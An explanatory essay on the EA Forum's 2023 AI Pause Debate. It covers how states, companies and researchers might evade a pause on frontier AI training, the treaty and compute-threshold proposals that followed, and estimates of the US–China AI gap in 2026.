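# Non-compliant actors in the EA Forum's 2023 debate on pausing AI

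## What was the 2023 debate, and who might not comply with a pause?

The AI Pause Debate was a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023 about whether people worried about artificial intelligence should press for a halt to training the most capable AI systems. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The Forum is its main discussion site, and many who write there regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised the debate. A recurring objection was that some state, company or research group would refuse to join a pause, break it in secret or move somewhere it didn't apply, so the pause would restrain only the developers willing to respect it.

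The worry is still current. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They said this was needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, major developers backed a call to slow down by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*), while policymakers struggled to agree on a response.

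### The letter of March 2023

The debate grew out of an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, the signatories wrote. Other AI work could continue. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how developers applied them.

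By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on its open letter, and the total later passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to concerns about rivals by saying that the request applied to a very small pool of developers and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This answer depends on the pause being short, so it doesn't support a halt of several years, which some of the debaters wanted.

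The Guardian (2023) reported on 21 September, while the debate was running, that the letter had failed to halt work on the most ambitious systems. Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, told the paper that he had not expected a halt. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which technology executives were stuck. This is also a problem of non-compliance, because no executive will stop without trusting the others to do the same.

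### Eleven invitations, nine authors

West announced the debate on 8 September. He thought the letter unlikely to succeed, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster). He based the format loosely on *Cato Unbound*, an online magazine in which invited writers respond to one another's essays. Eleven people agreed to take part, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. Three posts would open the debate on 16 September, one more would follow each day, and the blogger Scott Alexander would write a summary at the end. West hoped for a clearer view of the policy options and what might be wrong with each, though he did not expect a consensus.

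| Invited participant | Affiliation in West's list | First post |
|---|---|---|
| David Manheim | ALTER, a research non-profit | 16 September |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group | 16 September |
| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | 16 September |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts, a research group | 17 September |
| Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit | 18 September |
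| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | 19 September |
| Holly Elmore | AI pause advocate | 20 September |
| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | 21 September |
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI laboratory | 25 September |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory | None listed |
| Anonymous professor | An unnamed university | None listed |

The debate kept closely to its schedule. West had guessed that the last post would come on 24 September, and it went up at 01:05 GMT on the 25th, when it was still the 24th in America. Manheim wrote a second essay on the 22nd, and several people not on the list added their own posts.

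Two of the eleven seem never to have written theirs. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page, which collects the essays, has nothing by Shlegeris or by the professor, and neither does an older copy of the same EA Forum page. Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which came out on 10 October, does not mention a post by either of them. (The professor could in principle have posted under a name that nobody connected with the list.)

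### Pause, moratorium, threshold, overhang

In this debate, a pause meant a halt to training AI systems above some limit, not switching off systems already in use. Participants differed about how long it should last, what it should cover and who should enforce it, and Alexander complained that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. He did find that they shared a core proposal that governments would ban new "frontier" models, meaning those at or beyond the most capable level of the day, and enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips. Governments would use export bans on those chips and the usual diplomatic pressure against countries that stayed out. The anonymous researcher wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests showed that a model had reached a set level of ability.

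In the letter, "moratorium" meant a stop that governments would impose if companies would not stop by themselves. Manheim used the word for an international agreement that bans dangerous models until each has passed a review. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with Manheim on the need for "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations".

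Any such rule needs a limit that inspectors can check. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which caps the computing power a developer may use to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, totalled over the whole training run. This total is a fair proxy for a model's ability, though nobody can know in advance how dangerous the model will be, and computation on that scale requires a great many specialised chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", sets out two ways to enforce the threshold. Governments can control who obtains the chips, through licences and export controls, or regulate the hardware itself, so that only authorised operators can run data centres above the threshold.

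A fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive over time, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The anonymous researcher described a pause in which the resources needed to cause a catastrophe fall by roughly a factor of three each year, and regulators keep lowering the cap to match. In this scenario, the pause ends when governments replace it with another regime, or when the cap falls so low that someone breaks the law and builds the forbidden system.

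Compute overhang is the potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a limit on training is lifted. As Alexander explained it, AI improves because people find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause on training slows the development of methods a little but doesn't slow progress in chips. When the pause ends, every lab can use the accumulated improvement at once, so AI advances in one big step instead of a series of small ones that each give engineers a chance to find faults. A commenter under West's announcement warned that people used the term in several senses, of which this was the most common.

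*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the idea an exact form. Suppose that a laboratory's compute grows at a steady rate γ and that its research produces no new knowledge. Stopping costs it a fixed amount of research capacity, C, which it must make up before it reaches any later milestone. A milestone that would have come at time t₀ now comes at t_p, where

$$e^{\gamma t_p} = e^{\gamma t_0} + C$$

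C stays the same while the other terms grow exponentially, so the delay is shorter for more distant milestones. If compute doubles every year and the pause lasts one year, a milestone that was twelve months away when the pause began arrives seven months after work resumes, a delay of seven months. One that was twenty-four months away arrives about sixteen months after work resumes, a delay of less than four months. This calculation covers only one laboratory, and a rival that never paused would have had the whole year to work.

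### Four ways of not complying

People who said a pause would fail because someone would ignore it had different actors in mind, and a remedy for one may not work on another.

A company in a country that has joined the pause could tell the regulator that it has stopped training and carry on in secret. It would not need to hide a building full of chips, because its staff could rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in a country without a pause. The authorities at home would have full legal power over these people but would have difficulty finding them.

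A researcher can resign from an American laboratory and join a company in a country without a pause. This may break no law, and the US government cannot prosecute the researcher for it unless the pause also covers work that citizens do for foreign employers. A whole company can also move to such a country.

A state might also never join the pause. In Alexander's example, America pauses and China does not, and afterwards nothing has changed except that China has caught up. Such a state has promised nothing and can work in the open, so inspections are irrelevant. Members can instead make its work slower and more expensive, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, aims its export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment mainly at countries outside the agreement.

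The last case is a state that signs the agreement and cheats, opening its declared data centres to inspectors while funding a secret one. The draft treaty lists secret state-backed projects inside member countries as a separate threat from countries outside the agreement. It also describes how suspicion could do damage. Leaders who fear that another member is secretly building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves.

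The secret laboratory that rents its hardware abroad and the researcher who leaves both depend on a state outside the pause to give them somewhere to go. If every country with large data centres joined, both would find it much harder to carry on, and cheating by members would matter more. In a borderline case, a laboratory stays within the rules by building a model just under the official definition of "frontier", then gets more out of it by using it more efficiently.

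### The charge from Nora Belrose

Belrose argued against a pause on the opening day, and her post drew 167 comments, while Manheim's drew ten. She distinguished the pause that advocates would ideally impose from the one that existing governments were likely to enact. She thought a worldwide agreement was very unlikely because each country could gain so much wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. She also argued that not every government would accept the pessimists' view of how hard it is to make AI safe, and noted that the Chinese public was among the most optimistic about the technology. She therefore assumed that one or more Western countries would pause while AI kept improving elsewhere, somewhat more slowly, and listed ten effects to expect. She acknowledged that some of the list was probably wrong. Alexander later reprinted it on Astral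 Codex Ten.

She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries, training on hardware in countries without a pause to avoid detection and taking less care over safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would leave for laboratories headquartered outside the pausing countries, many of them working remotely. Governments outside would encourage investment and research to get ahead, and they too would be less careful than the pausing countries. Enforcement would weaken every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. On the trend she cited, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. As the outsiders caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would mount, governments would find it hard to lift it in stages, and the overhang would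 come into use all at once.

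## Could a pause work if some states and developers refused to comply?

David Manheim shared much of Belrose's pessimism about a pause by a few countries. In his opening essay he wrote that nobody would have good reason to believe a company or country that announced a halt by itself. Even a sincere halt, he argued, would do little about the race among everyone else and would favour the least responsible developers. He also thought an immediate, temporary pause would be impossible to monitor, let alone enforce, even if most parties agreed to it. He saw problems like these as reasons to want an international treaty, whereas Belrose saw them as reasons not to pause.

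Bensinger thought this was too hard on voluntary halts. Scientists have restricted their own research before, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and he didn't think this had led to widespread deception. A large company that made a clear public promise would need many employees to help it lie. If DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in enough detail that it had stopped frontier work, Bensinger could easily be 75% confident that it had, though 95% might be hard. He expected that someone would carry on in secret, and that relying on promises alone would eventually get everyone killed. But a halt by the leading companies might give the world years to set up an enforced global one.

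He also dismissed the worry that a pause would favour irresponsible developers. He thought the careful companies couldn't make smarter-than-human AI safe either, so it hardly mattered who built it first. Someone who expects careful developers to succeed, as Belrose did, has far more reason to worry about a pause that only those developers observe.

### A ban that would start in 2025

Manheim wanted every country to pass a law immediately that would take effect in 2025. It would ban anyone from training or deploying a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. No such body existed, so if negotiations dragged on, the law would have banned all larger systems by default. In the meantime, governments would build their capacity to monitor AI and require developers to register anything larger than GPT-3. He later compared the scheme to building regulations,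 under which a builder submits plans before starting and an inspector visits before anyone moves in.

No such ban took effect in 2025. That November, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which they wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Manheim's plan was therefore never tested against holdouts. The case that a pause could survive them still depends on comparisons with other treaties and on what inspectors could detect.

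A commenter asked Manheim how he would deal with Iran, North Korea and Russia, which might build their own chip factories, and whether attacks on those factories could lead to a much larger war. Manheim replied that none of the three made advanced chips or was near the frontier. He thought they had little chance of speeding up if manufacturers built monitoring into their chips and cloud companies restricted access to the chips they ran. He said export controls had helped to keep Iran and North Korea from nuclear weapons for decades. He also expected such states to feel less need for advanced AI under a global moratorium, because they wouldn't have to keep up with anyone. If the other countries signed, he thought, they could put off deciding what to do about rogue states for the rest of the decade, and maybe through the next one.

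This is a reasonable answer for the three countries the commenter picked, but it doesn't cover China. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, and they make China a founding member of their treaty alongside the United States. They also worry more than Manheim does about everyone else. They estimate that if the two powers stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

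### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In his second essay, Manheim conceded that treaties are "nearly certain to fail at their most extreme goals", such as completely preventing advances by countries that don't comply. He also accepted that a treaty can put countries that obey it at a disadvantage. Canada followed the rules and has no nuclear weapons, while North Korea has them. But South Africa gave up its nuclear programme, as did most of the other countries that had one in the 1970s, and Manheim had no doubt that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had slowed the spread of the technology.

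Gerald Monroe, who argued with Manheim at length in the comments, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He said that keeping nuclear weapons from powerful states had proved impossible, and that the superpowers negotiated limits only when they were tired of paying for their arsenals. He argued that a country that stopped developing advanced AI would give up enormous wealth and almost unlimited automated weapons because of dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated. Because countries had so much to gain from cheating, he thought an agreement had no chance. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful technology with immediate commercial or military value that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years.

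Manheim offered CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and human cloning as examples, but admitted that neither was quite what Monroe had in mind. Industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive, and cloning people would not help a country win a war. He also argued that a moratorium on untested systems is less restrictive than a ban on the whole technology, since developers could still build anything they had shown to be safe.

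Manheim wrote afterwards that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued from his nuclear analogy. He still didn't accept that it would take a series of extremely improbable events, largely because he expected countries to want to preserve the status quo. Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that governments might adopt a simple pause of fixed length, which Manheim considered useless and damaging. Belrose persuaded him that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values.

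*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, whereas they sell AI for programming, drug discovery and much else. Manheim's comparison leaves out this difference. A treaty would therefore cost its members more as more of their industries came to depend on AI.

A further difficulty follows from Manheim's comment to Monroe that a single nuclear weapon won't destroy the world, but a single misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) almost certainly would. The NPT can count as a success even though North Korea got the bomb, but an AI treaty that failed to stop one country from building such a system would, on Manheim's view, almost certainly end in catastrophe. The nuclear record is decent evidence that a treaty can delay the spread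 of a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent it. Delay might be enough if researchers used the time to learn how to make these systems safe.

### Could members resume if outsiders raced?

In response to the objection that a treaty would constrain everyone who obeyed it, Manheim wrote that any treaty would explicitly or implicitly allow its members to resume AI development if it became clear that countries outside it were racing to build AI. He thought it preposterous to think negotiators would forget to provide for this.

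Similarly, Article X of the NPT lets a member leave when "extraordinary events" threaten its interests, and North Korea invoked it to announce its withdrawal in 2003. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that other countries have never universally recognised the withdrawal, and that most states have followed the rules or yielded to pressure to do so. But the existing nuclear powers could still deter North Korea after it had built a few bombs. Governments would find it much harder to do nothing when a country abandoned an AI pause if they expected the first advanced AI to determine who dominated the world.

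A release clause helps members who fear that a rival will overtake them, as long as they notice in time and still have the chips and staff to restart. It does not help members who fear that nobody can control a superintelligence, because restarting only adds more people trying to build one. Scher and colleagues hold this second view. If a state races ahead, they propose export controls, then diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally whatever other means countries have to disrupt the work.

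The clause would also let a capable outsider end the moratorium. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) described progress in other countries as a deadline for ending the pause, and Manheim's clause would write that deadline into the treaty. Iran probably couldn't trigger the clause, because nobody would believe it was about to overtake the members, but China could do so just by staying out of the treaty and training large models openly. A member that regretted signing might also exaggerate what an outsider was doing, and the evidence would often be secret intelligence that other members couldn't check.

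A second problem comes from Manheim's exchange with Bensinger. Manheim argued there that companies facing a six-month pause would keep building data centres and preparing data, because they knew when they could start again. Under an open-ended system of reviews they might hold back, since regulators might never approve the models those investments were for. This would reduce the compute overhang but leave the members with less to restart with if an outsider raced. Companies that expected the release clause to come into force would still have a reason to keep building. Scher and colleagues favour holding back. Their treaty would allow limits on yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave and quickly build a superintelligence.

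### Chips as a chokepoint

Holly Elmore wanted a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to proceed. She thought governments could enforce it because few organisations were trying to build such models, and they all needed a great deal of computing power. Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, which a secret project would also need. Elmore acknowledged that these conditions might not last, but saw this as a reason to start early. She thought a pause would slow the changes that make monitoring harder and give governments time to adapt, so that they could at least slow illicit work for as long as necessary.

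The supply chain for AI chips was still narrow in late 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominated the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Monroe, though sceptical, agreed with Elmore about detection. He thought that a human-level system would need racks of specialised hardware that exist only in large data centres, and that governments could find these by keeping a register of who owned 10,000 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, or by looking for their heat and power consumption. He wanted such a register instead of a pause, but he doubted that any government would use the information to stop itself.

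Commenters under Belrose's essay also argued about non-compliance. One predicted that the United States would never audit its secret national laboratories, that China would check nothing, and that Israel would openly refuse to comply. Another answered that a treaty could give international inspectors full access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear sites. When a country expels those inspectors, others assume that it is building a bomb and respond with sanctions or threats. Such inspections would help against members that cheat but not against countries that never signed.

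### When training needs less computation

Elmore's argument gets weaker as training methods improve. Thomas Larsen, who wrote on the debate's opening day, estimated that the computation needed to build a dangerous system was falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Like the anonymous researcher, Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, which they take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. If a certain level of ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years at this rate it takes

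$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower one. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three a year, they would close that gap in about 4.2 years. A run too small to need approval could then produce a model that would once have required a run at the legal maximum. Better methods and the fall in chip prices that Belrose cited together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability roughly fourfold a year.

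Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of ordinary progress. An inspector might have little warning of the next jump.

A fixed limit can miss a near-frontier model. Scher and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, among that year's near-frontier models and put its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A commenter under Belrose's essay put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, five times as much. Manheim didn't say how he would measure "larger than GPT-4", but if he meant training computation, his ban would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 in the year the ban was supposed to start.

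The usual reply in the debate was that the threshold should move, though people disagreed about whether to raise or lower it. Elmore mentioned the researcher Jaime Sevilla's proposal for a "moving bright line", which would raise the limit on developers' computation on a schedule. Commenters liked this because a fixed cap becomes cheaper to break every year, and because gradual increases reduce the compute overhang. One commenter on Belrose's essay suggested starting at 10²⁶ operations and doubling the figure annually. This would slow AI down without stopping it. By Larsen's figures, companies multiplied their computing power by four each year while better methods made each operation worth 2.5 times as much, a tenfold gain in total. A cap that doubled every year would still allow a fivefold gain.

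Larsen proposed an international agency, an "IAEA for AI", that would keep the largest unmonitored stock of computing power below the amount needed to build a dangerous system. That limit would fall over time, and national regulators would enforce it. Instead of an immediate pause, he wanted the United States to start by tracking its own hardware, licensing large projects and giving a regulator emergency powers to stop them, and then to bring in other countries as they approached the danger level. For countries without adequate rules, he relied on tighter export controls, which he thought could hold them back for a significant period because the West controlled most of the supply chain. He offered no remedy for a country that got past the controls.

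A threshold that falls by a factor of three each year would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000 in a decade, so it would have to cover smaller and smaller machines. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it's unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that monitoring them would be wrong anyway. Larsen accepted that more and more actors would be able to build a given system, and said the world would have to use the extra time to work on safety.

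### The treaty proposals of 2025

The treaty outlined in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is the closest of the new proposals to Manheim's. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt work if the risks were unacceptable. Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on hardware. They propose chips built not to exceed a set amount of computation, or to stop working unless someone renews their licence. They would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation. They acknowledge that some of these hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

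The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on which Bensinger and Larsen both gave feedback, goes furthest. It would ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, to stop the amount of computation needed from falling. Manheim had assured readers that a moratorium would leave academic research on existing models alone. The research ban creates a new form of non-compliance that is harder to detect. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, especially if they were trying a different approach from today's.

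The draft has a rule that covers Belrose's secret laboratories. When a company in one country employs someone in a second country to run chips in a third, each of the three governments must stop the work if it is a member. The draft gives more attention to chip smuggling. Members would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) anywhere else. Members would also use sales records, electricity consumption and informers to find chips already sold, because a hidden stock is equally dangerous no matter how many chips are monitored. If members could not prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips.

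Countries outside the treaty would normally get no chips, while members could buy them and use them under supervision. This partly answers Monroe's objection, since a country that stayed out to get rich from AI would have to do without imported chips. The restriction would matter least to a country that could make its own.

Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring. Until the technology improves, supervision would mostly mean inspectors on site, and any chips they didn't watch would have to be switched off. One simple precaution is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre wired this way could serve users but couldn't train a large model.

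Members that suspected a hidden site could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The request would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on spying on each other, which the draft permits, and each would promise not to hide its facilities from the other's satellites.

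## When would slowing the leaders help those outside the rules?

Even a treaty with good inspections might not cover every capable developer. In *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), his essay for the debate, Zach Stein-Perlman asked when slowing some developers is still worthwhile if others carry on. He assumed that powerful AI will arrive sooner or later and that safety mostly means making it more likely to share its makers' aims. He did not consider which policies governments could be persuaded to adopt.

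Stein-Perlman's argument is about "critical systems", which would cause an existential catastrophe if deployed with the wrong goals, or could do something decisive to prevent one if their goals were right. He judged each way of slowing AI by its effect on four variables, starting with the time left until someone deploys such a system. More time helps safety researchers and regulators, and makes it easier to demonstrate the risks. He most valued the time just before deployment, which he called crunch time. Researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones, and a laboratory with time to spare is more likely to accept the extra burden of making its own system safe.

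His other two variables were how careful the laboratories building critical systems are and how inclined they are to coordinate instead of racing. He thought coordination would be easier if there were only a few leading laboratories, they were on good terms, and they were all in one country or in allied countries, partly because regulation could then stop the race.

A temporary halt delays critical systems, but it also shortens crunch time if progress then partly catches up with its old trend. A cap on computing power mainly slows the leaders, because followers still have room to grow beneath it. Stein-Perlman considered slowing mainly the leaders worse than slowing everyone equally, and possibly worse than doing nothing. This is a difficulty for compute thresholds, because followers could catch up with the leaders at the cap even if everyone complied.

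### Seven scenarios

| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally, by magic | Great | More time and a longer crunch time, at almost no cost |
| One careful leading laboratory slows now, alone | Bad | Less careful laboratories build the critical systems |
| All leading laboratories slow together in crunch time | Great | They spend their lead when time is worth most |
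| All leading laboratories slow together now | Bad | They spend their lead early and can't slow later |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Unsafe work stops everywhere, unless the treaty collapses |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Unsafe work stops in America, but outsiders may take over the frontier |
| US moratorium now | Bad | A short delay, then faster progress and more foreign competitors |

The treaty was called "great" on the condition that it defined dangerous AI well and had strong verification. If it collapsed, AI might advance faster, in more laboratories and more countries, than if nobody had signed it.

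Stein-Perlman's idea of strong US regulation was mainly oversight of large training runs. Regulators would cap the computing power, or test models during training and stop any run that failed until the laboratory could make the model safe. He called this "good" because it would prevent unsafe work by the companies then in the lead. But if laboratories beyond its reach overtook them, the rules and the companies that obeyed them would no longer matter, and he thought the regulation would probably have done more harm than good.

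He expected a short American moratorium to delay dangerous AI only slightly unless strong permanent rules followed it. Progress would speed up for a while afterwards, when AI was more powerful and each month mattered more. There would also be more leading laboratories, especially abroad, and he expected the new ones to be less careful. A long moratorium would delay dangerous AI longer, but outsiders would eventually overtake American companies. He had the same fear about strong regulation, so the difference between "good" and "bad" regulation is mostly how much each slows those companies.

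In the comments, Manheim objected to the whole method because the scenarios were end states and left out who would act and how negotiations would go. He argued that in politics, the way people pursue a goal determines what they end up with. Stein-Perlman agreed that thinking about end states wasn't enough, but called it a necessary first step that exposed real disagreements.

Another commenter used Manheim's point to defend an American moratorium, arguing that other countries could build a treaty on the precedent and that the United States was probably at least one or two years ahead. Stein-Perlman conceded that domestic policy can lead to international law and that this should count. His judgment of "bad" therefore applies to a moratorium that remains American. Someone who thinks a moratorium would quickly bring in other countries could reasonably judge it differently.

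### How outsiders could overtake

Stein-Perlman listed several overlapping ways laboratories outside American rules could take the lead. The United States might fail to recruit enough allies. Laboratories might move out of the participating countries, or those already outside might catch up quickly because the leaders had slowed. Export controls on chips might fail, as might other attempts to apply the rules abroad. All this would be more likely if safety requirements greatly slowed the laboratories that followed them, and if powerful AI took a long time to arrive, which would give outsiders more time to catch up.

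In his companion post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, he turned these worries into questions. "China" in the post could mean any foreign state, even Canada. How much would a given rule slow American companies? A rule that required only what they already did wouldn't slow them, but it wouldn't add much safety either. How much does Chinese progress depend on published or leaked American research? How far behind is China, how committed is it to frontier AI, and how well can the United States and its allies deny it both chips and rented computing power? Would the US government drop its own rules when it saw its lead shrinking? And would using up the lead now leave less for a better-timed slowdown later?

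He guessed that China was very unlikely to follow American rules by choice, and that leading American laboratories were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. On balance, he thought the US government should avoid slowing its leading laboratories much and prefer measures that don't slow them, such as incident reporting and legal liability, along with measures that slow foreign developers. He said he would change his mind if foreign laboratories turned out to be further behind than he believed, or American ones less safe by comparison.

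He couldn't answer two of the questions he considered most important, and asked readers for help. One was how far the United States could make its rules apply abroad. It already does this with chips, by restricting foreign-made products that contain American technology, although Chinese buyers have often found ways around the controls. These controls give the United States some influence over who can train large models, but no power to inspect a foreign laboratory or test what it builds. One commenter thought Canada would be fairly likely to copy American legislation if the United States tried to persuade it, and was less sure about other countries.

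His other unanswered question was whether a laboratory could effectively move to escape regulation. The same commenter pointed out that a company that moves still needs computing power somewhere, and suggested Canada and Mexico as good places for very large data centres. A company that moved its staff to Canada but kept training its models in Tennessee would still depend on machines that American regulators could switch off.

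Building new data centers takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data sheet on a large Chinese site, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Other companies may build faster, and a relocating laboratory could rent existing ones, but it would need a country that had enough spare chips and was willing to ignore the rules. Researchers can leave much more easily, so Belrose's brain drain is a more immediate danger than whole companies relocating.

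Stein-Perlman gave a different emphasis in a later email to Alexander, which Astral Codex Ten published with the summary of the debate. He wanted the leading laboratories to be few and friendly with each other, so that they could avoid racing near the end. He wrote that this was most of his concern about China, rather than worse values or even laboratories that were less careful. Since some of the leading laboratories would be Western anyway, he preferred all of them to be in the West, ideally in the United States. By this reasoning, a very careful Chinese laboratory that caught up with the leaders would still make things worse, because they would have one more competitor to coordinate with, under a different government.

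He also feared that the United States would notice China catching up and end the pause early. Some advocates hoped that a pause could last until human-level AI arrived, with the remaining progress coming from better methods and small permitted increases in computing power. Laboratories would then never get to use the compute overhang, but they would if the pause ended early. Manheim's plan carries the same risk, because it would let treaty members resume if outsiders raced.

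### The arithmetic of a lead

A simple illustration, which is not Stein-Perlman's, shows how several of his questions fit together. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead of an outsider and stops for P months. The outsider carries on at r times the leader's normal pace. When the leader starts again, its remaining lead in months is

$$L - rP$$

A leader that is eight months ahead and pauses for six months keeps a two-month lead if the outsider moves at the leader's normal pace (r = 1), and a five-month lead if it moves at half that pace (r = 0.5). If the outsider moves at one and a half times that pace, it ends the pause a month ahead. A leader with a lead of L months can pause for L/r months before the outsider catches up, which here is eight months at r = 1 and sixteen at r = 0.5.

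The formula treats r as fixed, but a pause would probably change it. As Stein-Perlman noted, one laboratory's progress tends to help the others, so an outsider would have less to copy once the leaders stopped. But Belrose expected foreign governments to invest more during a pause, and some of the leaders' researchers might join the outsiders. The formula also omits the overhang, which could let the leader jump ahead again after the pause, though this would shorten crunch time. Nor does it account for whether anyone would use the pause to make AI safer, which was the reason for having one.

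### How far behind was China in 2026?

The eight months in the example come from *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), in which the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

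DeepSeek's own figures showed the model roughly matching American models that were only two months old. If the American lead were two months instead of eight, a six-month pause would leave the American developers four months behind at r = 1 and one month behind at r = 0.5. The choice of tests changes the result by six months in this example, twice as much as the choice between the two values of r.

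CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because the centre chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. But the estimate dates from May 2026 and compares only released models, so an American laboratory with a stronger unreleased model would have been further ahead.

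The centre also found that the gap has tended to stay at roughly eight months. If so, Chinese developers have been moving at about the same pace as American ones. That puts r close to 1 in normal conditions, but nobody has measured r during a pause.

China was much further behind in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei was running the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and expected Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

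The same is true of chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They thought export controls made it unlikely that Huawei would catch up by 2030.

Chinese developers have stayed within about eight months of the frontier, although their largest data centres have perhaps a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American one. Single sites are a rough guide to a company's hardware, because companies can spread their work over several or rent chips abroad. Still, one would expect a wider gap if hardware alone determined it. If better methods bring a threefold gain a year, they would take about 2.4 years to make up a fourteenfold difference. Followers probably keep up partly by learning from what the leaders publish and release. In that case a halt in America would slow China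 as well, and r would fall below 1, though it's hard to say how far.

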